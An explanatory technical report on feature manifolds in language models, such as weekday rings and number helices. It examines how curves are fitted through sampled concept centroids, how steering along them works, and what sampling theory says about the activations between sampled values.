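# Interpolating between sampled points on numeric and cyclic feature manifolds in neural networks

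## What is a feature manifold, and what is the question about the gaps in it?

A feature manifold is a curve or surface, in a neural network's space of internal states, that researchers believe contains the states for one concept. The best-known example is for the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) first reported that when a language model processes the names of the days, the seven resulting states form a ring in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. Researchers have since described rings, open curves and helices for months, years, ages, letters and numbers. They usually measured the states only at separate values, such as the seven days, and then drew a curve through them. Such a curve can pass through every measured state and still cross regions between them where the model's states never lie.

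### From text to vectors

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies a position in the sequence, and at every position the model holds a vector, a list of numbers whose length stays the same from start to finish: some hundreds of numbers in small models, sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream. For the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's step as

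$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention update. The attention term moves information between positions, and the MLP term transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream vector into probabilities for the next token.

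Here, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position for a given input. The sentence "On Monday, she missed her train." therefore has many activations. The one at "Monday" after layer 2 differs from the one after layer 28. The full stop has its own activations, and attention may have carried information about the day into them.

Single entries in these vectors mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that connects to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers look for directions or shapes that involve many entries at once. The simplest candidate is a direction, with activations that extend further along it representing the concept more strongly. This suits concepts that come in degrees, but not the days of the week, because a straight line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends.

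### How seven points become a ring

To find the ring, a researcher writes sentences that differ only in the day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, used twenty templates like the one about the missed train and filled each with all seven days, which gives 140 prompts. Tuesday is here a concept value, meaning one value of the variable that the activations represent. Averaging the activations that share a concept value gives its centroid:

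$$c_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_{i,d})$$

with $x_{i,d}$ the $i$-th template filled with day $d$, and $n = 20$. Because every day appears in the same twenty sentences, whatever a sentence adds equally to all days shifts all seven centroids by the same amount and leaves their arrangement alone. Individual activations scatter around the centroids, so the ring is a ring of averages, and no single input need produce an activation exactly on it.

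Researchers differ in what they average over. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ask the model questions such as "What is two days after Monday?" and group the activations by the correct answer. Activations for "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both go into the average for Wednesday. Researchers use the name "weekday ring" both for the ring this produces, which arranges the days the model is about to output, and for a ring built from words such as "Monday" in a sentence, which arranges the days in the input.

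Activations with thousands of dimensions can't be plotted directly, so researchers compress them with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. The familiar pictures of feature manifolds plot the activations on two or three of these axes. Seven points, one for each weekday, can span up to six dimensions, so a flat plot can hide a bend. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) make this criticism of the usual top-down view of the weekday ring in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*.

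The researcher then draws a smooth closed curve, called the fitted curve, through the centroids. The researcher constructs this curve, and it isn't part of the model, which contains activations and weights. An arc is the part of the curve between two neighbouring centroids, and an intermediate point is a point on an arc away from every centroid.

Days and months are cyclic concepts, because the last value leads back to the first. Letters, ages, years and whole numbers are sequential. They have an order but don't loop back, so the natural curve for them is open, although numbers also show a helical arrangement that combines the two patterns. A closed curve through the centroids for the seven days of the week has seven arcs, and an open curve through those for a hundred ages has ninety-nine.

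For the gaps, though, it matters more whether a concept has anything between its named values. Seven and a half lies between the ages of seven and eight, and fractions lie between 42 and 43, but nothing lies between the letters m and n. Weekdays are harder to classify because they have only seven names, but the time they divide is continuous.

### Halfway between Monday and Tuesday

Modell and colleagues make this difficulty precise by treating a concept as a set of values with a distance between them. They suppose that a continuous one-to-one map takes each value to a direction in activation space. If so, the representation must have the same topology as the concept. A circle is represented as a loop, an interval as a curve, and a set of $m$ separate values as $m$ separate points.

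Under the hypothesis, the shape then depends on what "the day of the week" is. If it is a set of seven names, with distances that wrap around from Sunday to Monday, the hypothesis implies seven points with no arcs between them. If it is a moment in the week, like the position of a clock hand that goes round once every seven days, the hypothesis implies a complete loop. The seven centroids could sit in the same places in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which is right.

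The fitted curve does not answer the question about the gaps either. Gupta and colleagues give each position on the ring a coordinate between 0 and 1, with the days at multiples of 1/7. If Monday is at 0 and Tuesday is at 1/7, the halfway point is at 1/14, and the formula for the curve returns a full activation vector there, just as it does at 0. The vector itself does not show whether it came from the formula or was measured in the network.

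The point at 1/14 could stand for an intermediate time. If Monday's centroid corresponds to something like noon on Monday, then the point halfway to Tuesday is midnight. Engels and colleagues leaned towards this view when they wrote that the circles respect a continuous notion of time. If this view is right, the words "late on Monday" should produce an activation displaced towards Tuesday, and pushing an activation in that direction should make the model predict a later hour.

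The point could also mark uncertainty between the two days. One prompt that Gupta and colleagues wrote reads "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Position along the arc might encode odds of this kind rather than a time of day. If so, an activation exactly halfway should lead the model to split its probability evenly between the two names. However, the simplest mixture of two vectors is their average, and the average of two centroids lies on the chord between them, slightly inside the ring. For seven days evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the middle of that chord is at $\cos(\pi/7) \approx 0.90$ of the radius, so even a model that averaged the days would come close to the drawn curve but not quite follow it.

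Alternatively, the model may never produce an activation at the halfway point. In that case it has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle, and the arc between them is no more meaningful than a line joining the dots on a chart of population by country. Researchers call an activation off-manifold when it is unlike any that natural inputs produce. The halfway point would then be off-manifold even though it lies on the fitted curve, which is easy to miss when people call the curve itself "the manifold".

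The answer may differ between layers and between features. The arcs could be empty at one layer and occupied at another, or empty for weekdays and occupied for years.

### The continuity assumption and its two tests

Anyone who interprets an arbitrary point on the ring as late Monday, or as equally likely to be Monday or Tuesday, assumes that every point on the fitted curve represents a meaningful value of the concept. Gupta and colleagues call this the continuous manifold assumption, which this report shortens to the continuity assumption. To accept it, they require that ordinary inputs produce intermediate activations, and that intermediate values affect the model's later behaviour in ways that fit those values.

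Each condition is weak without the other. Suppose a natural sentence produces an activation on the arc between Monday and Tuesday. The displacement might have nothing to do with time or doubt. A remark about the weather could shift the vector in that direction by accident, and later layers might not use the shift. Occupancy, the fact that natural inputs produce activations in a region, doesn't establish what the region means.

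Effects on behaviour can also mislead. Researchers usually test them by steering, which means changing an activation while the model runs and observing how the output changes. But a model returns some output for any vector it receives, whether or not that vector would occur naturally. A standard transformer is also a continuous function of its activations, so moving an activation continuously from Monday's centroid to Tuesday's must change the output probabilities continuously too. Continuity therefore partly guarantees a gradual change in output. The evidence lies in how that change is distributed along the path and whether the outputs in the middle make sense for an intermediate value.

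The occupancy condition is also hard to refute completely, because a researcher has to guess which inputs might land on the arcs. Searching through clock times, for example, rules out only clock times. Large samples of ordinary text help because they do not require guessing what the arcs encode.

### Geometry, sensible response and use

Work on feature manifolds often fails to distinguish three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the activations for a concept have the proposed shape. Measuring the centroids is enough to establish their order around the ring, but establishing the arcs between them requires natural activations that lie on those arcs.

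A stronger claim is that the model responds sensibly when someone places its activation on the curve. The strength of this claim depends on what counts as sensible. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts from activations, requires that points sampled from a recovered shape decode only to valid instances of the concept and together cover all its values. A halfway point that makes the model output "Monday" meets the first requirement, since Monday is a valid day, but this doesn't support the idea that the halfway point has a meaning of its own.

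The strongest claim is that the model uses the shape, meaning that its processing of ordinary text depends on where activations lie along the curve. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, illustrate the problem by asking which month comes six months after August. A model could move six steps round a ring of months, or it could add six to August's number, eight, to get fourteen and convert that to February. Its activations for months might form a ring in both cases, but the model would use the ring for the arithmetic only in the first.

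Other fields have had to make the same distinctions. In *Use and usability*, a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate internal states that carry information from states that hold it in a usable format, and both from states that the system actually uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an intervention can show that a component affects behaviour without showing what job it does. This caution applies to steering. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) treats the ability to steer between day centroids by smooth interpolation as a sign that the manifold is functionally relevant. That is good evidence that the model responds to the intervention, but it leaves open whether the model's activations ever move along those arcs when nobody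 intervenes.

### Who depends on the arcs

These distinctions matter in practice because people want to use fitted shapes to read and control models. To read a model, they find the point on the curve nearest to an activation and report its coordinate. This procedure always returns a number, so if it returns 1/14, a monitoring tool might report "around midnight on Monday" when the activation is actually a noisy Monday, or something the curve was not meant to describe.

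The usual way to control a model through a manifold is straight-line steering, which moves the activation along the line between two centroids. On a perfect circle, the line from Monday to Thursday passes within about a quarter of a radius of the centre, far from any day. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for following the curve instead, because straight lines can cross "voids" where a model's output breaks down. The argument for this method, called on-curve steering, is strongest if the curve stays among activations the model can handle. If the model's activations never fall on the arcs between neighbouring days, the curved route from Monday to Thursday crosses three short gaps instead of one long one. That may not matter to someone who only wants to reach Thursday, since its centroid was measured, but someone who wants to stop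 partway, to make a model slightly less certain or an estimate slightly higher, relies entirely on the arcs.

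## How is a curve fitted through separate concept values?

Researchers usually fit a curve to the sampled points on a feature manifold using straight segments, a cubic spline, a fixed formula built from waves, or a penalised regression. Two of these curves can agree at every sampled value and still give different activations halfway between, because each method relies on a different assumption about the curve's shape.

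### Straight segments

The simplest curve joins each centroid to the next with a straight line. If $t$ runs from 0 at centroid $c_d$ to 1 at its neighbour $c_{d+1}$, the points between them are

$$\sigma(t) = (1-t)\,c_d + t\,c_{d+1}$$

and the midpoint is the plain average of the two. Only the two nearest centroids affect an arc, and the path has a corner at every centroid.

Straight segments are useful for measuring distance. Modell and colleagues linked each activation for a twentieth-century year in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to its ten nearest neighbours, then measured each activation's distance from 1900 along the links. Sorting by distance put the years in almost perfect calendar order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. This calculation uses only the lengths of the links, so it doesn't matter whether the model ever produces the activations along them.

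A segment between neighbours is much shorter than the line used in straight-line steering between distant values. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Llama 3.2 processes long series of random numbers, and its activations for series with means of 300, 350 and so on up to 700 form a curve. The midpoint of the straight line from 300 to 700 is meant to represent 500, but it lies well off that curve. The experiment compares this line with a spline that follows the intermediate centroids, including the one for 500. Part of the spline's advantage therefore comes from staying near more measured points, and a chain of straight segments between neighbouring centroids would share that part.

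### The interpolating cubic spline

Wurgaft and colleagues fit a smoother curve. They take the activations at the last token of each arithmetic question, reduce them to 64 principal components and average them by correct answer. They then fit a cubic spline through these averages. The averages come from only 49 questions for the seven weekdays, 84 for the twelve months and 48 for 24 letters, or about two per letter. Because the spline passes exactly through each average, it also reproduces any peculiarities of those few questions.

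Each centroid gets a coordinate $u_d$, called a knot, and the spline $\sigma(u)$ has to satisfy these conditions:

- Between neighbouring knots, every component of $\sigma$ is a cubic polynomial in $u$.
- At each knot the curve passes through the centroid, so $\sigma(u_d) = c_d$.
- The first and second derivatives, $\sigma'$ and $\sigma''$, don't jump at the knots.
- For days and months the spline is periodic, meaning that $\sigma$, $\sigma'$ and $\sigma''$ match where the end of the curve meets its start. For letters and ages it is natural, meaning that $\sigma''$ is zero at both ends.

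These conditions determine the curve uniquely. Seven weekdays need seven cubics, which have 28 coefficients in each dimension. The values at the two ends of each arc give 14 equations, and the matching derivatives give another 14. Among all smooth curves through the same centroids at the same coordinates, the solution has the smallest total squared second derivative. It bends as little as possible, like a draughtsman's elastic ruler passing through a set of pins. Using it to fill the gaps between centroids assumes that the activations also bend as little as possible there.

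Every point on the spline is a weighted sum of the centroids, with weights that depend only on the coordinates. If the seven days have equally spaced knots and Monday is at 0, the point halfway to Tuesday is

$$\sigma(\tfrac{1}{14}) \approx 0.601\,(c_{\text{Mon}}+c_{\text{Tue}}) - 0.128\,(c_{\text{Sun}}+c_{\text{Wed}}) + 0.037\,(c_{\text{Sat}}+c_{\text{Thu}}) - 0.018\,c_{\text{Fri}}$$

The midpoint contains no measurement beyond the seven averages, and Friday's average slightly affects the curve between Monday and Tuesday. Fitting the curve before or after PCA gives the same result if the coordinates stay the same. Gupta and colleagues fit their spline in the full residual stream, but projecting it onto 64 components would give the same curve as fitting it in those components.

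### Midpoints on a perfect circle

The difference between segments and splines is easiest to see where the answer is known. Put $n$ points $P_0, P_1, \dots$ at equal spacing on a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are separated by the angle $\theta = 2\pi/n$. The centre, $P_0$ and $P_1$ form a triangle with two equal sides, and the line from the centre to the middle of the segment splits $\theta$ in half. The midpoint of the segment is therefore at radius

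$$\cos(\theta/2) = \cos(\pi/n)$$

which is 0.901 for seven points and 0.966 for twelve.

For the periodic spline, put the knots at the whole numbers and write $M_k$ for the second derivative at $P_k$. A cubic is completely determined by its values and second derivatives at its two ends. Requiring the slopes of adjacent cubics to match gives

$$M_{k-1} + 4M_k + M_{k+1} = 6\,(P_{k-1} - 2P_k + P_{k+1})$$

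By symmetry, every $M_k$ points from $P_k$ towards the centre and all have the same length, so $M_k = -mP_k$ for some number $m$. The two neighbours of any point on the circle add up to $P_{k-1}+P_{k+1} = 2\cos\theta\,P_k$, and the same holds for the second derivatives. Substituting both gives

$$-m\,(4 + 2\cos\theta)\,P_k = -12\,(1-\cos\theta)\,P_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{6(1-\cos\theta)}{2+\cos\theta}$$

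A cubic's value halfway along its interval is the average of its end values minus one sixteenth of the sum of its end second derivatives. Hence

$$\sigma(k+\tfrac12) = \frac{P_k+P_{k+1}}{2} - \frac{M_k+M_{k+1}}{16} = \left(1+\frac{m}{8}\right)\frac{P_k+P_{k+1}}{2}$$

The spline's midpoint is farther from the centre than the segment's midpoint by a factor of $1+m/8$, at radius $(1+m/8)\cos(\pi/n)$. For seven points, $m = 0.861$ and the radius is $1.1076 \times 0.9010 = 0.998$, which is about fifty times closer to the circle than the segment's midpoint. For twelve points, $m = 0.280$ and the radius is 0.9998.

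That accuracy depends on the true curve being a circle. Modell and colleagues found that the day and month rings also move up and down along a third principal component. Suppose that part of this movement were a sine wave with three cycles around the ring of days. The spline would still pass through all seven days, but the same derivation with $3\theta$ in place of $\theta$ shows that it would reproduce only 0.51 of the wave's value at each midpoint between them. Straight segments would reproduce 0.22.

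### How the choice of coordinate moves the midpoints

The researcher has to assign the coordinates before fitting. Gupta and colleagues use the calendar index, $u_d = d/7$. For days and months, Wurgaft and colleagues use each centroid's angle in the plane of the top two principal components,

$$u_d = \mathrm{atan2}(\mathrm{PC}_2, \mathrm{PC}_1)$$

where atan2 is the function that turns a pair of coordinates into an angle. For letters and ages they use position in the sequence.

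On a perfectly regular ring, using the index or the angle as the coordinate would give the same curve, but real rings are less regular. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps between neighbouring weekdays ranging from 44.33 to 59.81 degrees. The widest and narrowest arcs cover equal stretches of the coordinate if it is the index, but the widest covers 35% more than the narrowest if it is the angle. The choice also changes the curve itself, because the spline matches derivatives taken with respect to the coordinate.

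In two dimensions, the effect on the midpoints is modest. On a circle where one arc has a 44-degree gap on one side and a 59-degree gap on the other, and the remaining gaps are equal, a spline fitted with index coordinates puts that arc's midpoint about 0.6 degrees from the angular middle, toward the narrower gap. Using the angle as the coordinate can cause larger distortions if the ring also varies along other components, because the angle depends on only two. Two centroids might have similar angles but lie far apart in the third component. The spline then covers a long distance over a short coordinate interval, which can make the neighbouring arcs bulge.

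### A fixed formula

For numbers, researchers often choose the shape of the curve before fitting it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for a whole number $a$ from 0 to 99 as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

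with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The term $a$ moves the activation steadily along a line while each cosine and sine pair moves it round a circle, and together they form a generalised helix. A Fourier analysis of the activations, which separates them into waves of different frequency, showed strong components at periods 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten.

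To fit the formula, they reduced the activations to 100 dimensions with PCA and used linear regression to find the coefficient matrix $C$. Its nine columns generally can't reproduce a hundred different activations exactly, so the helix passes near them instead of through them. The waves continue between the samples, so going from 42 to 42.5 turns the period-10 pair by 18 degrees, the period-5 pair by 36 and the period-2 pair by 90. The period-2 sine is zero at every whole number and largest in magnitude halfway between them, so the samples don't determine its contribution at the halfway points.

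Fitting sine waves allows movement between neighbouring values that a cubic spline would smooth away. When the assumed shape is right, the fit gives the correct result by construction. For example, a single sine and cosine fitted to points on a unit circle place every midpoint at a radius of exactly 1. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) relaxes part of the assumption by using a probe, a small model trained to read a value from activations, to learn the frequency, phase and amplitude of each wave. The shape between whole numbers must still be a sine wave.

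Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, also start from an assumed shape but fit in the opposite direction. They specify the distance $d(y_i, y_j)$ that the shape implies between any two labels. For a circle it is $2\sin(\pi\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the shorter way round between the labels as a fraction of a full turn. They then look for a linear map $W$ that gives the activations those distances, by minimising

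$$\sum_{i \le j}\left(\lVert W(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\right)^2$$

The map usually reduces activations to three dimensions, where many different activations share the same point, so a position on the ideal circle doesn't identify a single activation to steer towards. The method is better suited to comparing shapes. Its candidate shapes include a set of equally distant clusters, which has no arcs. Tiblias and colleagues caution that competing shapes often receive similar scores.

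### Penalised regression on individual activations

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, fits a curve without computing centroids. His method, the Manifold Probe, uses individual pairs of an activation $x_i$ and a concept value $z_i$, such as a release date written as a decimal year. It looks for a function $f$ of the concept value that a linear readout of the activation can predict well:

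$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\ \Big\{\lambda_f\int f''(z)^2\,dz \;+\; \lambda_w\lVert w\rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_i e_i^2\Big\}, \qquad e_i = f(z_i) - (b + w\cdot x_i)$$

The error $e_i$ is the difference between the readout $b + w\cdot x_i$ and $f(z_i)$. The term with $\lambda_w$ penalizes large readout weights, and the integral is the roughness penalty, which grows as $f$ bends more sharply. Modell requires $f$ to have a mean of zero and a mean square of one over the data, because otherwise the probe could reach a perfect score by setting everything to zero. He builds $f$ from cubic B-splines, which are short, smooth bumps made of cubic pieces.

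After finding one function, the probe searches for another that is uncorrelated with those already found, and repeats this $d$ times. A second regression finds the direction $u_k$ in activation space that goes with each function $f_k$:

$$\min_{u_k,\,c_k}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i - u_k f_k(z_i) - c_k\rVert^2, \qquad \hat\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z)$$

The fitted curve $\hat\phi(z)$ is defined for every $z$ in the range. It may not pass through the average activation for any value, even after correcting for the probe centring it on zero, partly because the probe penalises roughness. If the activations for 1987 lie to one side of their neighbours, an interpolating spline bends to reach their average. The probe's curve bends only if the improvement in fit outweighs the added roughness, so values near 1987 also influence the curve there. As $\lambda_f$ grows, $f$ flattens towards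 a straight line, and Modell uses the data to choose how much bending to allow.

The number of functions also limits the fit. With $d = 3$, the curve lies in three dimensions, so it cannot reach averages that extend into others. The probe also selects functions for how well a linear readout predicts them, rather than for how well they reproduce the activations. When values are continuous, there may be only one activation at a given value, so an exact fit would have to pass through each input's activation.

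All these constructions require each input to be labeled with its concept value. *Curveball Steering* (2026) instead derives curved paths from polynomial kernel PCA, a nonlinear form of PCA that doesn't require these labels.

### From a point on the curve to a steered activation

Steering needs one more step, because a real activation contains much more than the concept. Gupta and colleagues replace a prompt's activation $a$ with

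$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c$$

where $\sigma(u)$ is the target point on the curve and $c$ is the centroid of the prompt's own value. For a sentence about Monday, $c$ is Monday's centroid. If $r = a - c$ is whatever distinguishes this sentence from the average Monday sentence, then $x = \sigma(u) + r$. The intervention changes the day and keeps the rest. When $u$ is the sentence's own day the activation stays as it was, and when $u$ is another day the change is the difference between two centroids. The steered activation lies on the curve itself only if $r$ is zero.

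The alternative is to replace the activation with the point on the curve. This removes $r$, so every prompt continues from the same vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark do this when they test whether their helix keeps the information the model needs for addition. Replacement doesn't require knowing the prompt's own value, but it can erase information that later layers need about the sentence.

For on-curve steering, Wurgaft and colleagues overwrite the activation's 64 principal components with the point on the spline and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For straight-line steering, they replace the entire activation with a point on the line between two full centroids. The two methods therefore differ in how much information from the prompt they keep, as well as in the path they follow, and some of the difference in the model's output could come from the lost information.

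Modell adds a multiple of the target point, $x = a + \alpha\hat\phi(z)$, without subtracting anything for the prompt's original value. Steering a 1987 song towards 1987 therefore still changes its activation, whereas Gupta and colleagues' formula would leave it unchanged.

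## How much do the samples fix about the curve between them?

Seven centroids determine a curve around the weekday ring only if the curve contains no wave with more than three cycles. Without a restriction of this kind, infinitely many smooth curves pass through the same seven points, and they can be arbitrarily far apart at the midpoints. Sampling theory, the mathematics of reconstructing a signal such as sound from separate measurements, gives exact answers for both the ring and the number line.

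### Seven points and the seventh harmonic

Let $\theta$ be the position around the ring, running from 0 to $2\pi$, with the days at $\theta = 2\pi d/7$ for $d = 0, \dots, 6$. Any smooth closed curve is a sum of harmonics, which are waves that complete a whole number of cycles around the ring:

$$\gamma(\theta) = a_0 + \sum_{k \ge 1}\left(a_k\cos k\theta + b_k \sin k\theta\right)$$

Each $a_k$ and $b_k$ is a vector in activation space. Harmonic 0 is the constant $a_0$, the centre of the ring, and a perfect circle needs only harmonic 1 in addition. Harmonics 0 to 3 have seven vectors between them. Seven centroids supply seven equations in each dimension, so exactly one curve made from these harmonics passes through all the days. Its point halfway between Monday and Tuesday is

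$$0.642\,(c_{\text{Mon}}+c_{\text{Tue}}) - 0.229\,(c_{\text{Sun}}+c_{\text{Wed}}) + 0.159\,(c_{\text{Sat}}+c_{\text{Thu}}) - 0.143\,c_{\text{Fri}}$$

The cubic spline gives Monday and Tuesday weights of 0.601 each and Friday a weight of only −0.018. Both rules are reasonable and use the same seven averages, but they put the midpoint in different places unless the ring is very close to a circle.

Higher harmonics make the problem worse because they match lower ones at every day. At $\theta = 2\pi d/7$, $\cos 4\theta$ equals $\cos 3\theta$, and $\sin 4\theta$ equals $-\sin 3\theta$. This is aliasing, where two waves of different frequency agree at every sampled point but differ between them. From the centroids, a researcher can work out only the total of the cosine coefficients $a_3 + a_4 + a_{10} + a_{11} + \dots$, and has to assume that the later terms are zero to get $a_3$. The strengths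 of harmonics 1 and 2 depend on the same kind of assumption.

Harmonic 7 completes a full cycle between each day and the next, so at the days it looks like a constant. Take any curve through the centroids, choose a direction $v$ of length 1, and add

$$A\,(1-\cos 7\theta)\,v$$

The added term is zero at every day, where $\cos 7\theta = 1$, and moves the curve by $2A$ at every midpoint, where $\cos 7\theta = -1$. If the ring has radius 1 and $A$ is 0.1, each midpoint moves by a fifth of the radius. The centroids stay where they were for any value of $A$, so they put no upper limit on how far the midpoints can move.

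The samples don't restrict $v$ either. Seven centroids span at most six dimensions, and every point on the spline is a weighted sum of the centroids, so the spline stays within those six dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in most of the weekday experiments, has 4,096 dimensions. If the model has states between Monday and Tuesday, they could differ from both days in any of the other 4,090.

A curve with this extra wave can look ordinary. With $A = 0.1$ and $v$ perpendicular to the plane of a circle, the new curve is only about 11% longer than the circle, but its total squared second derivative is 13 times as large, so a spline would never produce it. Minimal bending is an assumption of the spline, and the activations at the seven days give no evidence for it.

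Patterns that repeat seven times occur around the weekday ring. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly a late layer responds to small changes in an early activation at 56 positions around the ring, eight for each arc. The response had seven dips, one at each weekday. Measurements at the seven days alone would have missed the pattern. The researchers could measure between the days because steering can place an activation anywhere, but measuring where the model's own activations go requires inputs that produce them.

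### Waves that agree at every whole number

Whole numbers give the same ambiguity on a line. A wave with period 10 completes a tenth of a cycle from one whole number to the next, and a wave with period 10/9 completes nine tenths. For every whole number $a$,

$$\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot 9a}{10} = \cos\left(2\pi a - \frac{2\pi a}{10}\right) = \cos\frac{2\pi a}{10}$$

because $2\pi a$ is a whole number of turns. Both cosines are −0.309 at 3 and −0.809 at 4. At 3.5 the slow wave gives −0.588 and the fast one +0.588.

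The cosine and sine together give the position of a point moving round a circle. From 3 to 4, the slower wave's point moves 36 degrees forward. The faster wave's point reaches the same place by moving 324 degrees backward, just as a wheel on film can seem to turn the wrong way. Halfway there, the two points are on opposite sides of the circle. If a model had an activation for 3.5, we couldn't tell from the whole-number activations alone which side it was on. Choosing the slower wave is a convention, though often a sensible one.

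Period 2 is the limiting case, with exactly two samples per cycle. The cosine with this period alternates between 1 and −1 at the whole numbers, so a regression can estimate its size. The sine is zero at every whole number, so it adds a column of zeros to the regression Kantamneni and Tegmark used to fit their helix, and any coefficient for it fits the data equally well. They report that the sine term was negligible and leave it out when they compare the parts of the helix. But a solver that chooses the smallest coefficients consistent with the data will return zero for the sine whatever the model does. At 3.5 the cosine is zero and the sine is −1, so any period-2 contribution at the halfway points comes entirely from the sine term, which samples at whole numbers can't determine.

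The number of samples can also affect which waves a Fourier analysis detects. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a strong period-2 component when they analysed 360 whole numbers, roughly 0 to 359, but not when they added one more. A standard Fourier analysis of $N$ values tests waves that complete a whole number of cycles over those values. A wave of period 2 completes 180 cycles over 360 values and 180.5 over 361, so the second analysis does not test exactly that period. Kantamneni and Tegmark treat the spectrum as preliminary and base their claim that period 2 matters on later interventions.

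### What an error bound requires

If the true curve is smooth, the cubic spline is very accurate. Hall and Meyer (1976), in *Optimal Error Bounds for Cubic Spline Interpolation*, proved that a spline $s$ through samples of a function $f$ satisfies

$$\max|f - s| \le \frac{5}{384}\,h^4 \max|f''''|$$

where $h$ is the largest gap between samples and $f''''$ is the fourth derivative. The function must have a continuous fourth derivative, and the spline must match either its true slope or its true second derivative at both ends. A spline that matches the slopes is called clamped. Hall and Meyer also showed that no constant smaller than 5/384 works for all such functions.

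The bound also applies to a closed ring, which has no ends, because one can treat the ring as a long line that repeats every seven days. Far from the ends of that line, the choice of end condition makes almost no difference.

For seven points on a circle of radius 1, $h = 2\pi/7 \approx 0.898$ and the fourth derivative never exceeds 1. The bound is therefore $0.0130 \times 0.649 \approx 0.0085$. The actual error at the midpoints is smaller, about 0.002. Doubling the number of points would divide the bound by 16.

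To use the bound, the researcher has to know or assume the curve's fourth derivative. A wave with $k$ cycles and amplitude $B$ has a fourth derivative of up to $k^4B$, so the bound grows as the fourth power of the frequency. For a third-harmonic wave, the bound is $0.68B$ and the spline's actual error is up to $0.49B$. For the seventh-harmonic wave from the previous example, the bound is about $20A$ and the actual error is $2A$. The bound is correct in both cases, but it is useless in the second because $A$ is unknown. Estimating the fourth derivative from the centroids doesn't help, because the same aliasing affects the estimate.

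Wurgaft and colleagues fit the open curves for letters and ages with a natural spline, which has zero curvature at its ends. *Cubic spline functions revisited* (2025) points out that this lowers accuracy there if the true curve is still bending. For a long, open chain of points along a circle, spaced like the seven weekdays, a natural spline misses the midpoint between the first two points by about 0.04 of the radius, nearly twenty times its error far from the ends.

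*How well does a spline fit a function?* (2023) presents a 1973 theorem by Hall in which the extra error term halves with each interval from the end. For evenly spaced points the effect shrinks faster, to about 27% of its size with each interval, so with 91 ages it does much damage only in the first and last few arcs. Other end rules avoid the problem, including one called not-a-knot, which makes neighbouring pieces near the end follow the same cubic. For this rule, *Cubic spline functions revisited* reports an error bound with a constant of 10.85/384 on evenly spaced data with two well-placed extra points. That constant is about twice the clamped one, and it is still multiplied by an unknown fourth derivative.

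### When samples recover the shape of a ring

Sometimes a researcher only wants to know whether the activations form a loop, not exactly where each arc runs. This is a question of topology, and Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2004), in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, give a condition under which the samples are enough to answer it.

The condition depends on the reach of the shape, which is the largest distance $\tau$ such that every point closer than $\tau$ to the shape has a single nearest point on it. For a circle, $\tau$ is the radius, because the centre is equally far from every point on the circle. Sharp bends reduce the reach, as do places where separate parts of a curve pass close to each other.

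Now draw a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around every sample. If every point of the shape lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of some sample, and if

$$\varepsilon < \sqrt{\tfrac{3}{5}}\;\tau$$

then the union of the balls can shrink continuously onto the shape. It therefore has the same number of separate pieces and the same loops. Put another way, no point on the shape may be farther than $\tfrac12\sqrt{3/5}\,\tau \approx 0.387\tau$ from its nearest sample. *Determining homology of an unknown space from a sample* describes this distance as the farthest one can go within the shape from the samples.

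On a circle of radius 1 with $n$ equally spaced samples, the points farthest from any sample are the midpoints of the arcs, which are $2\sin(\pi/2n)$ from the nearest sample. This distance is 0.445 for seven samples, which is too far, and 0.390 for eight, which just fails. Nine samples meet the condition at 0.347, and twelve months on a perfect circle would meet it easily at 0.261. The real weekday ring does worse than seven equally spaced samples because its gaps are uneven. The widest gap that Gupta and colleagues measured is 59.81 degrees, which on a circle would leave a midpoint 0.516 from the nearest day.

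The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Balls centred on seven equally spaced points on a unit circle join into a ring with an open centre at any radius between 0.434 and 1, which correctly matches the circle's shape. So samples that fail the condition may still come from a loop.

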